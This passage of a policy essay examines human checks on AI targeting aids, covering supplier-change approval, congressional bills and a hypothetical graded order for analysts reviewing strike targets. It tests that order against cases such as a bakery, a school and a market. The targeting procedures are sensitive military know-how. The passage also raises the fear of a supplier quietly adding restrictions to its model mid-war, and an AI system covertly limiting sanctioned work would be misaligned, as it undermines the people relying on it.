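NSPM-11's provisions on using several suppliers and approving changes to models strengthen the government's position. The approval requirement would prevent a supplier from quietly adding a restriction in the middle of a war, which was the fear that persuaded the appeals court. The department could also use contracts to support firmer rules on checking, by requiring suppliers to provide logs, show where each piece of information came from, and hide the program's answer until the analyst has given their own.

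### Bills in Congress

Congress could set limits that bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses. Unlike most other proposals, the Senate's defence bill covers decision aids, but its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" contains no specific requirement that an auditor could check.

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The first two bans closely resemble Anthropic's restrictions. They are clearer than the defence bill, but they wouldn't restrict decision support at headquarters, because a commander who approves a warehouse strike in 20 seconds has still authorised it.

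Neither bill therefore contains a specific duty for the analyst. A short amendment could add one without putting numbers in the statute, for example by requiring the secretary to set minimum checks for each type of decision aid and to report every year on how often units failed to carry them out. Both the defence bill and Slotkin's bill expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

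### A graded order for the targeting cell

Each of these rules is too strict for some targets and too lenient for others, so drafters could vary them by use. The colonel might give the order below to the analysts who look for launcher stores. The numbers are invented.

| | No homes within 300 metres | Homes within 300 metres |
|---|---|---|
| **Launcher about to fire** | One analyst checks live video | One analyst checks live video and the legal adviser advises |
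| **Store that will still be there tomorrow** | Image less than a week old, one independent source, ten minutes' review | Image less than a day old, one independent source, written reasons, and 30 minutes' review by each of two analysts working separately |

Some rules apply throughout. The commander must approve each strike individually, and the approval lapses after six hours. Only an officer outside the cell may classify a launcher as about to fire. The program may not propose individual people as targets. The order covers every target, including those from an old database. Anyone who notices a reason for doubt must raise it, even when the checks are complete.

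The colonel can use the order to calculate how many analysts are needed. Suppose 50 proposals arrive in a day: five urgent ones that take two minutes each, 30 stores away from homes, and 15 near homes. Reviewing them takes about 20 hours, or three analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the program proposed 500 targets a day in the same proportions, the colonel would need 26 analysts or would have to leave most of the files unopened. The order therefore caps the tempo, but the cap rises if the army pays for more analysts.

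It works well when a launcher is about to fire from an empty field. An analyst watches the video, the officer outside the cell confirms the classification, and the commander can decide within minutes.

It would probably also save the bakery. The building is in a town, so analysts need an image less than a day old and a source that the program didn't use, and two analysts must each give their own answer. The captain whose patrol drove past could be that source. But an image taken by a drone at three in the morning wouldn't show anyone queuing outside, so the drafters should ask for a daytime image as well.

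A target like the school in Minab is a harder test. The order covers targets from an old database, so it would have applied to the school, and a recent image would have shown the playground. An order limited to the AI program's own proposals might not have covered it. But a commander under the pressure of a very large opening attack could have suspended the order.

Bad weather makes the order too strict. Suppose cloud covers a town for three days while intercepted calls and a trusted informant indicate that rockets are in a warehouse there. The order forbids the strike because nobody can get a new image, and the enemy moves the rockets on the fourth day. The colonel could let a general waive the image requirement if the analysts write down why, but then a general who is keen to strike may waive it every week.

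The order is too lenient if families take shelter in a warehouse eight hours after the drone has passed over it, because the image is still recent enough, the sources agree, and both analysts approve. Only a last look at the warehouse before the weapon lands could prevent the strike. The colonel could require one when the aircraft has a camera and the weapon can still be diverted, but not for a missile fired from hundreds of miles away that nobody can redirect.

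The order also fails at a market held every Thursday beside a launcher store, on open ground 400 metres from the nearest home. The analysts' image dates from Monday. Because no homes are within 300 metres, the order requires only one analyst, one other source and ten minutes. The colonel could add markets to the second column, then schools, clinics and bus stops, and would still leave something out. Replacing "homes" with "places where civilians are likely to be" would cover them all, but analysts would then have to judge what "likely" means before they knew which checks to do.
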